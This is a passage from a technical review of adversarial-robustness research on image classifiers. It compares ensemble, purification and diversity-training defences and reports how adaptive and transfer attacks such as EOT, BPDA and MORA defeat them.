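The revised version also tested 22 members on CIFAR-100. The step-by-step attack fooled the majority vote on 7.4% of images under a tight limit on the size of the change, and on 71.8% under the loosest limit. The changes under the loosest limit averaged 22% of the image's size, roughly 30/255 per colour value, so the vote's accuracy at the usual 8/255 remains unknown. Meng and colleagues then tried a joint attack that averaged the gradients of all the members the attacker knew. It succeeded more often as it covered more members, without needing larger changes. It also took longer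 to compute, which they count in Athena's favour.

### Number, variety and knowledge

Meng and colleagues incorrectly attribute the disagreement to the earlier combinations having fewer than three members. One earlier combination, attacked by He and colleagues, had three detectors, and the specialist ensemble had 21 classifiers, nearly as many as Athena used on CIFAR-100.

Variety among the defences is a better argument for combining them. The revised study compared mixed ensembles with ensembles that used only rotations or only shifts. On CIFAR-100, the mixed ensembles had the lowest error rates in most cases, by a wide margin. But the attacks in this comparison seem to have been designed without taking the ensemble into account, so the result only shows that variety helps against attackers who are unaware of the ensemble.

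Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested whether number and variety are enough against an informed attacker. Their defence draws on 33 kinds of transformation, including noise, blur, compression and geometric changes. It applies several of them in random order to each of many copies of the image, and averages one classifier's probabilities over the copies. They tuned the settings to make the defence as robust as they could, and then designed a better attack on it:

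| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| Basic EOT attack | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| Improved attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

The defence therefore gave almost no protection on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, despite using 33 kinds of transformation. Athena trains a separate classifier for each transformation, so this is not an exact test of it. But AutoAttack overestimated the defence's accuracy by 79 points, so Athena's results under weaker attacks are poor evidence of its strength.

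Sitawarin and colleagues also found one reason why earlier tests of such defences were unreliable. The paper that introduced BaRT, a similar barrage of random transformations, used BPDA with small networks trained to imitate each transformation. These networks were so inaccurate that they weakened the attack. In a rebuilt version of BaRT on Imagenette, accuracy was 52.32% under this attack, 36.49% when the attack treated every transformation as doing nothing in the backward pass, and 25.24% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed.

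Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how much the attackers knew. Athena did well against attackers who knew little or nothing about the ensemble, while He and colleagues tested only attackers who knew everything. When Meng and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of Athena, its accuracy also fell sharply, but only when the attacker made large changes to the image.

### Voting side by side and running in series

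The way a developer connects the parts also determines what an attacker has to achieve. If any one of several detectors can reject an image, the attacker has to fool all of them with the same image, so adding a detector can only reduce the attacker's options. Adding detectors also tends to cause more false alarms, because the system rejects every clean image that any detector wrongly flags.

A majority vote offers no such guarantee. Suppose a robust classifier shares a three-way vote with two weak ones. The attacker can ignore the robust classifier and push the weak ones towards the same wrong label, so the system is less secure than the robust classifier alone. Similarly, under the strongest DeepFool attack, Athena's accuracy rose at first as Meng and colleagues added members, but fell beyond a certain number because most members misclassified the attacked images.

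Results for the same attack show how much an ensemble's accuracy depends on its voting rule. To motivate their design, Meng and colleagues calculated the accuracy of an "ideal" ensemble that counts as right whenever at least one member is right. With 57 members, it passed 95%. A developer cannot build this ensemble, because choosing the right member requires knowing the answer. None of the five actual voting rules exceeded 50%. A defence that handles a given attack helps little if the other members outvote it.

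When a purifier feeds its output to a classifier, by contrast, an image that fools neither part alone can still fool the two together. Errors on clean images can also accumulate from one step to the next, as they did with PixelDefend and AID-Purifier. In Athena, each classifier trains on images altered by its own transformation, and the vote can correct individual mistakes. This is probably why Athena's clean accuracy on MNIST was slightly higher than the undefended classifier's.

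A parallel design is therefore less likely to do harm, particularly if any part can reject an image on its own. It makes an attack difficult only if images that fool all the required parts at once are rare.

### Ensembles trained to disagree

Some developers have tried to make such images rarer through training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained several networks together and rewarded them for ranking the wrong classes differently. The networks can then all give the right answer while tending towards different mistakes. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) trained the members so that a change that raises one network's loss tends not to raise the others'. They proposed this as a defence against attackers who cannot access the ensemble and must develop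 their attacks on a model of their own. In its survey of earlier work, *Learning from Peers* (2025) still describes varied outputs and low transfer of attacks between members as the field's two main aims.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested 13 published defences, nearly all of which had already faced attacks adapted to them, and weakened every one. Three were ensembles:

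- The diverse ensemble of Pang and colleagues had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at the small ε of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The original attacks ran for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different kind of attack brought it down to 0%.
- Verma and Swami gave each network a different yes-or-no question about the classes and combined the answers with an error-correcting code. Accuracy at 8/255 fell from a reported 57% to below 20% once the attack used a different loss and skipped some numerically unstable steps in the way the system merged its outputs. Aiming at each wrong class in turn, with five attempts per class, brought it under 5%.
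- EMPIR takes a majority vote among one ordinary network and two that store their numbers at very low precision. An attack on the plain average of their probabilities left 1.5% accuracy, even though the real system counts votes.

The first case reveals the most about the idea of diversity, because the attackers needed no special technique for several networks, only an ordinary attack run for long enough. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) suggests that combinations have potential because attacks built for one defence often fail on another. But this only protects against an attacker who targets one defence at a time, and an informed attacker can optimise against all of them together.

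### Additions to adversarially trained models

Tramèr and colleagues also tested defences whose developers had combined them with adversarial training. One was mixup inference, by another group led by Pang, which blends the input with other images and averages the logits over 15 blends. Each blend is 60% input and 40% a randomly chosen image from a different predicted class. Blending is meant to shrink the perturbation and move the image away from the point where the attack works best.

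On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained base model alone kept 42.5% accuracy. With mixup inference, it kept 63.4% against an attacker who did not know about the blending, and about 57% against the developers' own adapted attack, which computed several complete perturbations and then averaged them. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every step, so that each step followed an averaged gradient. This lowered accuracy to 43.9%, 1.4 points above the base model, and they expected more repetitions to lower it further.

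ME-Net deletes a large share of an image's pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its developers trained the classifier on the reconstructed images, and in one version they also used adversarial training. That version's accuracy was 50% under the developers' own attack, but 32% when Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions. The same network with adversarial training alone reaches over 40%. Adding ME-Net therefore lowered accuracy under attack by at least eight points, even though the classifier had trained with it from the start.

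A third defence used ten adversarially trained detectors, one for each CIFAR-10 class, and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. A better-targeted attack reduced its accuracy from 55% to 37%, again below that of ordinary adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that these defences fell short because the attack used during training could not find the images that fool the combined system, so the system never learned to resist them. Sitawarin and colleagues had the same difficulty when they added adversarial training to their random transformations. On CIFAR-10, the combination looked more promising than on Imagenette but was still less robust than standard adversarial training alone.

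### A voting rule that hid the gradient

A more recent ensemble defence did no better. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's "Ensemble everything everywhere" gives a network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and takes a separate prediction from each of several inner layers. A rule called CrossMax merges the predictions. It rescales the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then gives each class its third-highest score across the layers, which prevents one overconfident layer from deciding the result.

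Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the system with the developers' code and no adversarial training. At 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and fed the resulting images to the original system. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 32.6%, compared with 54.0% when the same kind of attack targeted the original system directly. CrossMax had been hiding the gradient more than correcting errors. The same kind of test could settle the doubts about CARSO's merging formula. When they also averaged over the random noise, used more steps and changed the loss, the system's accuracy fell to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

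These figures come from 100 images per data set, so they could be off by a few points, but not by enough to make the defence effective. They replace earlier figures from a flawed version of the attack, which ran in several stages and applied the 8/255 limit to each stage separately, so the total change could far exceed it. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported even higher robustness when they added adversarial training, but they did not release those models, so nobody has tested that combination in the same way.

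## Attacks that carry over from one defence to another

A researcher can measure how often two defences fail on the same images by making attacked images against one and counting how many also fool the other. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Hanrui Wang and colleagues (2026) did this within three groups of defences: purifiers, adversarially trained classifiers, and robust image encoders for models that answer questions about pictures. Their attacker has full access to one system, the surrogate, but cannot query the target or use its gradients. The transfer rate is the share of these images that the target gets wrong.

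If transfer rates are high, an attacker can use a public purifier to develop attacks that get past a private one. Switching at random between several purifiers would also give little protection.

### Controls against inflated transfer rates

Many transfer tests use an ε of 16/255 and count any wrong answer as a success. A change that large can damage a picture enough to confuse most models, even if they share no weakness. Wang and colleagues tested this on ordinary classifiers. Their strongest attack, computed on a ResNet-50, fooled three other architectures 71.9% of the time on average at 16/255, but only 14.3% at 4/255. In a targeted attack, where the attacker must produce one chosen wrong label, the success rate at 16/255 was 11.7%.

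They therefore used 4/255 for their main tests and added targeted attacks as a check. They also chose 500 test images that every system was supposed to classify correctly without an attack. To compare strong and weak targets, they divided the transfer rate by the target's own failure rate:

normalised rate = transfer rate / failure rate when the target itself is attacked

For example, a target that fails on 5% of transferred images and on 20% under a direct attack has a normalised rate of 25%.

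### Eight purifiers and one surrogate

For the purifier tests, Wang and colleagues put each purifier in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. The targets were two filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure and the two tested on web-shop pages, SSNI and DC. The surrogate was DDIM, a fast diffusion purifier from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* by Lee and Kim (2023). It removes noise in three steps, so the attacker can compute a gradient through the whole purifier. The attack was plain PGD with 40 steps, each averaging five gradients.

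The last three columns give the share of images that each target got wrong at 4/255, depending on the system the attacker had used.

| Target purifier | Clean accuracy | Classifier alone | DDIM and classifier | Gaussian filter and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 87.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% | 99.8% |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 89.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% | 100.0% (direct attack) |
| JPEG | 89.4% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 39.4% |
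| DiffPure | 95.2% | 6.0% | 63.6% | 7.8% |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.4% | 24.8% | 80.8% | 54.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 95.4% | 5.0% | 58.0% | 7.8% |
| DC | 95.6% | 6.0% | 69.6% | 10.6% |
| SSNI | 97.8% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 16.2% |

The published averages, which include the classifier without a purifier, are 93.5% for clean accuracy, 25.7% for the attack on the classifier alone and 80.4% for the attack through DDIM. Averaged over only the eight purifiers, the figures are 92.7%, 16.5% and 79.5%.

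Every system was supposed to have classified all 500 clean images correctly, but the mean filter's accuracy on them was only 87.0%. Up to 13 points of its 94.2% failure rate may therefore be unrelated to the attack. The targeted test largely avoids this problem, because an ordinary error rarely produces the attacker's chosen label. At 16/255, targeted images made through DDIM succeeded against the eight purifiers 80.9% of the time on average, compared with 2.4% for images made on the classifier alone.

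How well the attacks carried over depended heavily on the surrogate. Images made through the Gaussian filter fooled DiffPure only 7.8% of the time, barely more than its 4.8% error rate on clean images. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak purifier leaves the attacker many pixels to change, and a stronger one then smooths out much of that change. An attack made through DDIM already has to get past a diffusion purifier, so it usually gets past simple filters too.

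The attacker also had the exact classifier used in every target. Wang and colleagues kept it fixed to isolate the effect of the purifier, and they point out that attacks made on the filters still transferred weakly, so a shared classifier is not enough by itself. Sharing the classifier probably helped a lot, though. Without purifiers, plain PGD images made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary architectures only 2.8% of the time at the same ε. An attacker who had to guess both the classifier and the purifier would probably do much worse than 80%.

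### Transfer between adversarially trained models

Adversarially trained classifiers shared far fewer failures. Wang and colleagues tested four robust ImageNet classifiers with different architectures, using PGD at 4/255. Direct attacks fooled them on 14.2% to 42.0% of images, while transferred attacks fooled them on an average of 5.8%. The normalised rates ranged from about 10% to 32% and averaged 18%. The normalised rate would be about 3% for ordinary classifiers, which usually fail on nearly every image under direct attack.

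Robust classifiers share more weaknesses with each other than ordinary classifiers do, but a transferred attack still failed on about 94% of images. The normalised rates may be too high, because the direct attacks ran for only ten steps and a stronger direct attack would increase the number these rates are divided by.

Attacks rarely transferred between an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one, even though the two share an architecture. PGD images made on the ordinary model fooled the robust model 0.4% of the time, and those made on the robust model fooled the ordinary model 5.6% of the time.

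Three other studies also found that robust surrogates work better against robust targets:

- Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 models at the usual small values of ε. Against defended models, even the least effective defended surrogate cost the target 4.61 points more accuracy than undefended surrogates on CIFAR-10, and 1.71 points more on ImageNet. Against undefended models, undefended surrogates did better by 49.20 and 25.05 points.
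- Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, found that robust surrogates raised success against robust ImageNet models by 6.49 points on average at 4/255. With an ordinary surrogate, one of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded 87.39% of the time against an ordinary model but 2.17% of the time against a robust model from 2020.
- Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, report a much larger effect. Robust targets kept 48.1% accuracy on images made with ordinary surrogates, but only 13.2% on images made with robust ones. They used an ε of 16/255, eight times what their robust models had faced in training, so much of the loss may come from general damage to the pictures.

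At small ε, robust models share some failures, but an attacker gains only a few points by switching to a robust surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a developer can benefit from hiding whether a model is defended, because an attacker does best with a surrogate of the same kind as the target.

Transfer was stronger between robust image encoders. Wang and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, and changed only the encoder that turns the image into input for the language model. With robust encoders, direct attacks at 4/255 caused wrong answers on 12.8% to 13.8% of questions. Attacks transferred between these encoders did so on 6.0% to 11.8%, for normalised rates of about 43% to 91%. All three encoders are adversarially trained versions of the same network, CLIP, which may explain some of the transfer. But it cannot explain all of it, because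 attacks made on the original CLIP succeeded against the robust versions at most 0.6% of the time.

### Adversarial sensitivity maps

Wang and colleagues wanted a measure of similarity between defences that did not depend on the success of a particular attack. Their adversarial sensitivity map gives every colour value in an image one of three labels. For a classifier, the label depends on the gradient G of the loss at that position:

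- +1 if G is above 0.00001, so raising the value noticeably increases the loss
- −1 if G is below −0.00001, so lowering it does
- 0 otherwise

The map ignores the size of the gradient beyond this threshold. Wang and colleagues compare two maps by treating each as a long list of numbers and taking the cosine of the angle between them. With only these three labels, the cosine simplifies to

similarity = (a − d) / √(m₁ · m₂)

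where a is the number of positions where both maps have the same non-zero label, d the number where they have opposite ones, and m₁ and m₂ the numbers of non-zero labels in each map. If each map has 100 non-zero labels, with 50 matching and 10 opposed, the similarity is (50 − 10) / 100 = 0.4.

JPEG has no useful gradient and diffusion purifiers are random, so purifiers need a different method. The researchers add a random pattern to the image that moves every colour value up or down by 16/255. They purify the result ten times, average the outputs, and subtract the average output for the unaltered image. After repeating this for five patterns, they label each position:

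- 0 if the output never changes by more than 2/255
- −1 if it always changes by more than that and in the same direction, although the added noise went both ways
- +1 in all other cases, where the output still depends on the noise and an attacker may be able to use it

Across 100 images, similarity was positive for every pair of robust classifiers and close to zero for any pair that included an ordinary one. Normalised transfer was also higher between robust classifiers. The encoders showed the same pattern. But Wang and colleagues compare the two sets of results by eye and give no correlation, so it is unclear how well similarity predicts transfer for a particular pair.

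The maps do not predict every case of transfer. At 16/255, PGD images made on a robust classifier fooled ordinary ones 78.5% of the time, although the maps of robust and ordinary classifiers share almost nothing. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to the general damage a large ε does. The similarity between two maps is also the same in both directions, while transfer often isn't, as with the purifiers. Wang and colleagues therefore also count the sensitive positions a purifier leaves when choosing a surrogate, and prefer one that leaves few.

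All pairs of purifier maps had similarity scores above zero, but two unrelated maps can also score above zero if +1 is much more common than −1. If 80% of the positions in each map were +1, 10% were −1 and 10% were 0, all placed at random, the expected similarity would be (0.8 − 0.1)² / 0.9, or about 0.54. Comparing each pair with shuffled versions of its own maps would show how much of the score comes from real agreement. Until someone does this, the attack results are much better evidence of shared weaknesses among purifiers than the maps are.

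### Compression purifiers with realistic output

Some purifiers resist attacks much better than others of the same type. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested purifiers that compress an image and rebuild it, placed in front of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Compression discards fine detail, which may include the attack. Some learned compression networks then fill in plausible new detail, such as leaf texture on a tree. Their training rewards both closeness to the original and realism, which means looking like a natural photograph even if the details differ.

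One of these networks, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, so Räber and colleagues could test the effect of realism within a single network. They attacked the whole stack at 4/255, using 5,000 images:

| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

JPEG kept 0.26% under the 400-step attack. The realistic version of CRDR did much better, but it still lost more than two thirds of its correct answers. Its lead comes partly from higher clean accuracy, although it also kept a larger share of its correct answers (31% against 17%).

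Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes a purifier harder to attack and that gradient masking does not explain the difference. They find some masking in CRDR, but about equally at both realism settings. At 8/255, they also attacked the most realistic version using gradients from a less realistic one. This attack was stronger than the one using the version's own gradients, lowering accuracy to 21.18% rather than 24.32%.

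Hyperprior, an older compression network, was a clear case of masking. At 4/255, it kept 78.84% accuracy under PGD with its own gradient, but only 0.98% when the attacker took gradients from a small network trained to imitate it. The same kind of attack failed against Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier, probably because the small network could not reproduce the purifier's random variation. Accuracy was 68.0% without an attack and 69.0% with one at 8/255. DDIM may have been a good surrogate for other diffusion purifiers because it is also a diffusion purifier.

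Nobody seems to have tested whether adversarial images made through DDIM also fool CRDR. Wang and colleagues found an 82.2% transfer rate for JPEG, the only compression purifier they tested. But JPEG was one of the weakest compression purifiers that Räber and colleagues attacked, so this rate is little evidence of how well attacks transfer to compression with realistic output.

### From purifiers to robust classifiers

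Wang and colleagues' results show that different purifiers can fail on the same images. They did not study transfer between purification and adversarial training, so their results do not show whether a purifier and a robust classifier share failures in this way. No published study seems to have measured this for diffusion purifiers.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest experiment. It measured how well attacks transfer between adversarially trained classifiers and two defences that alter the input. BaRT-10 applies random transformations. Trash is Treasure alters each incoming image by using it to attack a helper model, then passes the result to a classifier trained on such images. The attacks used an ε of about 8/255 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that every defence had classified correctly. The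 table shows how often each target failed.

| Images made against | Robust ResNet | Robust vision transformer | BaRT-10 | Trash is Treasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet | – | 12.1% | 17.8% | 19.8% |
| Robust vision transformer | 14.0% | – | 44.3% | 78.3% |
| BaRT-10 | 16.8% | 9.2% | – | 17.5% |
| Trash is Treasure | 1.8% | 4.4% | 24.9% | – |

Attacks on the two input-altering defences rarely fooled the robust classifiers, but images made to attack the robust vision transformer fooled Trash is Treasure 78.3% of the time. That version of Trash is Treasure also uses a vision transformer as its final classifier, which probably explains much of the transfer. Attacks on one robust classifier fooled the other, which has a different architecture, only 12.1% or 14.0% of the time, depending on the direction. Whether two systems used the same type of defence therefore did not reliably predict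 transfer in this experiment. A cleaner test would measure transfer between an ordinary classifier behind a diffusion purifier and a robust classifier of the same architecture.

Lee and Kim put diffusion purification in front of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked the combination with PGD at 8/255, averaging over the purifier's randomness. The classifiers were less robust with the purifier than without it. The DiffPure paper had reported a gain from such a combination, but only under the unreliable adjoint attack.

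Räber and colleagues added a high-realism version of CRDR to 11 of the best robust ImageNet models on RobustBench. Every model became less accurate, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on clean images and by 3.9 to 6.0 points under PGD at 4/255. The paper leaves some doubt about whether the attack took the purifier into account. If it did not, the result is even worse for CRDR.

They suggest two possible reasons but did not test either. Compression may remove features that robust models rely on, or the robust models may be so closely fitted to clean and PGD-attacked images that they handle the purifier's output less well.

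## What diversity between defences has to mean

Compression and diffusion purifiers work on very different principles from adversarial training, yet both have lowered the accuracy of robust classifiers under attack. Combining defences that work differently is therefore not enough to improve robustness. Developers often credit a combination's success to the "diversity" of its parts, but they use the word for at least five properties, only some of which make a system harder to attack.

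### Five properties called diversity

Diversity can mean that two defences work in different ways. Hwang and colleagues meant this when they credited the gains from PixelDefend and AID-Purifier to the purifiers' different aims. This kind of diversity has no standard measure, but a researcher can compare the training objectives or check whether two purifiers move images to regions of different probability. Neither comparison predicts whether combining the defences will help. Wang and colleagues found, in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, that attacks computed through one diffusion purifier also got past blurring and JPEG. Attacks adapted to one defence also carried over to several others in work by He and colleagues, who suggest this as one reason combining defences helps so little.

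Diversity can also mean that two defences fail on different images. To measure this, a researcher attacks each defence separately and compares the lists of images on which the attacks succeeded. Meng and colleagues relied on this property when they calculated the accuracy of an "ideal" ensemble that is right whenever at least one member is. The lists predict a gain for a system that refuses to answer when its two defences disagree, because it gives a wrong answer only when both do. If no allowed perturbation of an image fools defence A, the image is safe in such a system however weak defence B is. The lists are much less useful for predicting the gain from votes, averages and stacks, where the defence that gets an image right may not decide the answer.

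Other researchers count two classifiers as diverse if the pixel changes that fool one barely affect the other. Measures of this include transfer rates, the sensitivity maps of Wang and colleagues, and the angle between the two classifiers' gradients. Kariyappa and Qureshi trained ensembles to have this property. It predicts that an attack computed on one part of a defence will often fail on another, but not what happens when an attacker targets both parts at once.

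A combination may instead bring together protection against different types of attack. A researcher can measure this by testing each part under several perturbation limits, such as ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, and then counting the images that the combination classifies correctly under all of them. The case for putting diffusion purifiers in front of robust classifiers rests on this property, as did the case for feature squeezing, which combined rounding with a median filter. Such a combination should do better against an attacker who can choose the type of attack, but only if each part keeps its strength inside the combination. A part can also make the classifier easier to fool with attacks that the part wasn't designed to stop. In He and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, putting a 5 × 5 pixel median filter in front of an undefended classifier reduced the average distortion needed to fool it from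 1.38 to 0.612.

Finally, a combination may make the attacker do more work or hide information from them. Researchers can measure the number of queries or the computing time that an attack needs, or how far accuracy falls as the attacker learns more about the defence. Athena's developers counted the long running time of attacks as an advantage, and systems that switch at random between defences rely on hidden information. Diversity of this kind predicts a gain only while the attacker lacks the time or the knowledge. Attackers can also use diversity. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* recommends computing attacks on more, and more diverse, surrogate models, because such attacks transfer better.

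### Independent failures and an attacker who chooses

Statistical independence is the wrong test of diversity between defences when an attacker chooses the inputs. It is a natural goal for a backup system because two independent parts rarely fail at the same moment.

Suppose that defences A and B each give a wrong answer for 10% of the allowed perturbations of an image. If their failures are independent, both fail for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the perturbations, so random noise defeats the pair a tenth as often as it defeats either defence alone. But an attacker searches for a perturbation in that 1% and uses it every time. The image then lowers robust accuracy as much as it would if the pair failed for every perturbation.

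Independence guarantees that a successful attack exists if each defence can be beaten alone. If A fails for a share a of the perturbations and B for a share b, both fail for a share a × b, which is above zero whenever a and b are. Adding more independent defences shrinks this share but never reduces it to zero. Five defences that each fail for 10% of perturbations all fail together for 0.001%. An attacker making 5,000 random guesses would beat all five only about 5% of the time, but would almost certainly beat two. Independence can therefore make an attack take more work, but an attacker who follows gradients needs far fewer attempts than one who guesses.

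What matters is each defence's failure set, the set of all allowed perturbations of an image that make the defence give a wrong answer. Call these sets F_A and F_B. A system that is wrong only when both parts are wrong is safe on that image exactly when

F_A ∩ F_B = ∅

or in words, when no perturbation belongs to both sets. This is a strong form of dependence, because B has to be right every time A is wrong.

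A tester can look for an overlap between F_A and F_B by running an attack that raises the losses of both parts together, for example by always working on the part that is further from failing. Transfer tests are weaker evidence, because an attack on A alone finds only a few members of F_A, and these may all lie outside F_B even if the two sets overlap.

In a stack, even failure sets that do not meet give no protection, because f(g(x)) has a failure set of its own. Let an image be the point 0 on a line, which an attacker can move anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the purifier be

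g(x′) = 1.5 · |x′|

An ordinary classifier is correct for inputs between −0.2 and 2, so it fails if the attacker moves the image to −0.5. Behind the purifier, it only receives values between 0 and 1.5, so it is always correct. A robust classifier is correct between −1.2 and 1.2, so it is always correct without a purifier. Each defence therefore has an empty failure set when used without the other. But if the attacker moves the image to 1, the purifier changes it to 1.5, which the robust classifier gets wrong. The stack fails for every input more than 0.8 from the original.

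### Programs that fail together

Independence is also rare in practice, as software engineers found in the 1980s. One proposal for critical systems was to have several teams write the same program separately and combine the versions' outputs by vote. The expected reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, using 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system that students at two universities wrote from the same specification.

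Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 130 such inputs. Programmers working separately had made equivalent mistakes on the difficult parts of the problem.

Shared difficulty alone can cause a gap of this size. Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails on 10% of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program fails on 1% of all inputs, so independence predicts that both fail on 0.01%. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, ten times as high, even though neither program's mistakes influence the other's.

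Image classifiers have the same problem, since some pictures are harder to classify than others and most defences learn from the same training set. Knight and Leveson also tested random inputs, whereas an attacker would have searched for the 1,255 on which more than one program failed.

### Training classifiers to fail differently

If diversity does not arise by itself, developers can try to train for it. Three methods did this for ensembles of classifiers, using increasingly direct measures of shared weakness. Although these are ensembles rather than stacks, they are the best available test of whether engineered diversity holds up against an informed attacker.

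ADP, the method of Pang and colleagues, rewards differences in the members' second choices. During training it removes the top class from each member's list of probabilities and treats the rest as a vector, scaled to length 1. The reward grows with the volume that these vectors span. If three members all answer "cat", the reward is larger when their second choices are "dog", "frog" and "truck" than when all three are "dog". Pang and colleagues reason that the remaining classes include every wrong label an attack could produce, so disagreement about them should make attacks transfer less well between members. However, members that disagree about the wrong classes on a training image may still agree on an image that an attacker has altered.

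Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, work with the attacks themselves. They take an image x and an unrelated image s, and alter s within a limit ε until one member mistakes it for x:

x′ = the z that minimises ‖h(z) − h(x)‖², with |z − s| ≤ ε

Here h is the output of one of the member's inner layers. The result, x′, still looks like s but produces nearly the same activity in that layer as x does. Yang and colleagues then train the other members to give x′ the label of s, and repeat this for each member in turn. This teaches the members to resist each other's weaknesses without requiring any of them to lose its own.

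The method greatly reduced transfer. In ensembles of three small networks on CIFAR-10, at ε of about 8/255, only 3–6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another. The figure was 60–70% for ADP and over 80% for two of the three members trained with Kariyappa and Qureshi's method. But Yang and colleagues report that accuracy was still low when the attacker had full access to the ensemble. They designed the method mainly to stop attackers without access, and they warn that such attackers can sometimes extract details of a hidden model.

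*TRS* (2021) explains why a measure based on gradients can mislead. For two classifiers with losses L₁ and L₂, the alignment of their gradients at an image is

S = (∇L₁ · ∇L₂) / (‖∇L₁‖ · ‖∇L₂‖)

S is 1 if both losses rise fastest in the same direction, 0 if the two directions are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Attacks can still transfer when S = 0, because a gradient describes the loss only very close to the image, and an attacker moves some distance away, where the gradients may be quite different. Two classifiers can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have nearly the same boundary between classes.

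The missing condition is smoothness. A classifier is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance, so a small β means that the gradient at the image is still informative further away. For an attack that aims at a chosen wrong label, *TRS* proves that

P(both fooled) ≤ (c₁ + c₂) / ( m − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

where c₁ and c₂ are the classifiers' average losses on clean images, m is the smallest loss that either assigns to the attacker's label on a clean image, B is the largest gradient size, and S is the highest alignment over all images and labels. The perturbation's ℓ2 size is at most ε. The theorem applies only while the denominator is positive. If β is large, the last term makes it negative, and low alignment guarantees nothing.

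Alignment also has a surprisingly small effect in the formula. Reducing S from 1 to 0 lowers the bracket from 2 to about 1.71, a 15% reduction. Smaller gradients, which reduce B, can have a larger effect.

The training method in *TRS* therefore penalises both alignment and large gradients, and it searches for the largest gradients in a region around each image. It penalises the absolute value of S because classifiers with opposite gradients would make contradictory predictions. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only for low alignment kept 56.1% accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack at ε = 0.02 (about 5/255), but 0.0% under PGD with 50 steps. With both penalties, accuracy was 44.2% under FGSM and 15.1% under PGD. At ε = 0.01, the full method kept 50.5% under PGD, while the alignment-only version again kept 0.0%. Smoothness contributed slightly more than alignment to the full method's robustness,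 so much of the gain may come from more robust individual members rather than from diversity between them.

### What later attacks left of the gains

Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced an ADP ensemble's accuracy to 0% when Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) designed MORA, an attack for ensembles in general. They designed it because diverse members can hide the gradient. When the members' gradients point in different directions, their average is small or misleading, which slows an ordinary attack. MORA gives more weight to the members whose scores most affect the ensemble's answer, and it stops attacking members that are already wrong.

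The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 0.01, or about 2.6/255, for ensembles that average their members' probabilities. Each cell gives the earlier figure, then the figure under MORA.

| Training method | 3 members | 8 members |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 29.12% → 0.34% | 20.20% → 1.32% |
| Kariyappa and Qureshi | 19.48% → 0.51% | 56.31% → 27.44% |
| DVERGE | 47.42% → 25.26% | 59.63% → 55.57% |
| TRS, retrained | 19.71% → 7.60% | 23.64% → 15.64% |

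The TRS figures are hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues had to train those ensembles themselves with the published code, and their versions reached only about 70% clean accuracy. Even under ordinary PGD, these versions were far less robust than the original paper reported.

DVERGE did much better than the others, and its robustness grew with the number of members. Some of that robustness may come from what is effectively adversarial training, since each member learns to classify images that attack the others. The gain was limited to very small perturbations. At ε = 0.02, most of the ensembles that Yu and colleagues tested had accuracy at or near 0%.

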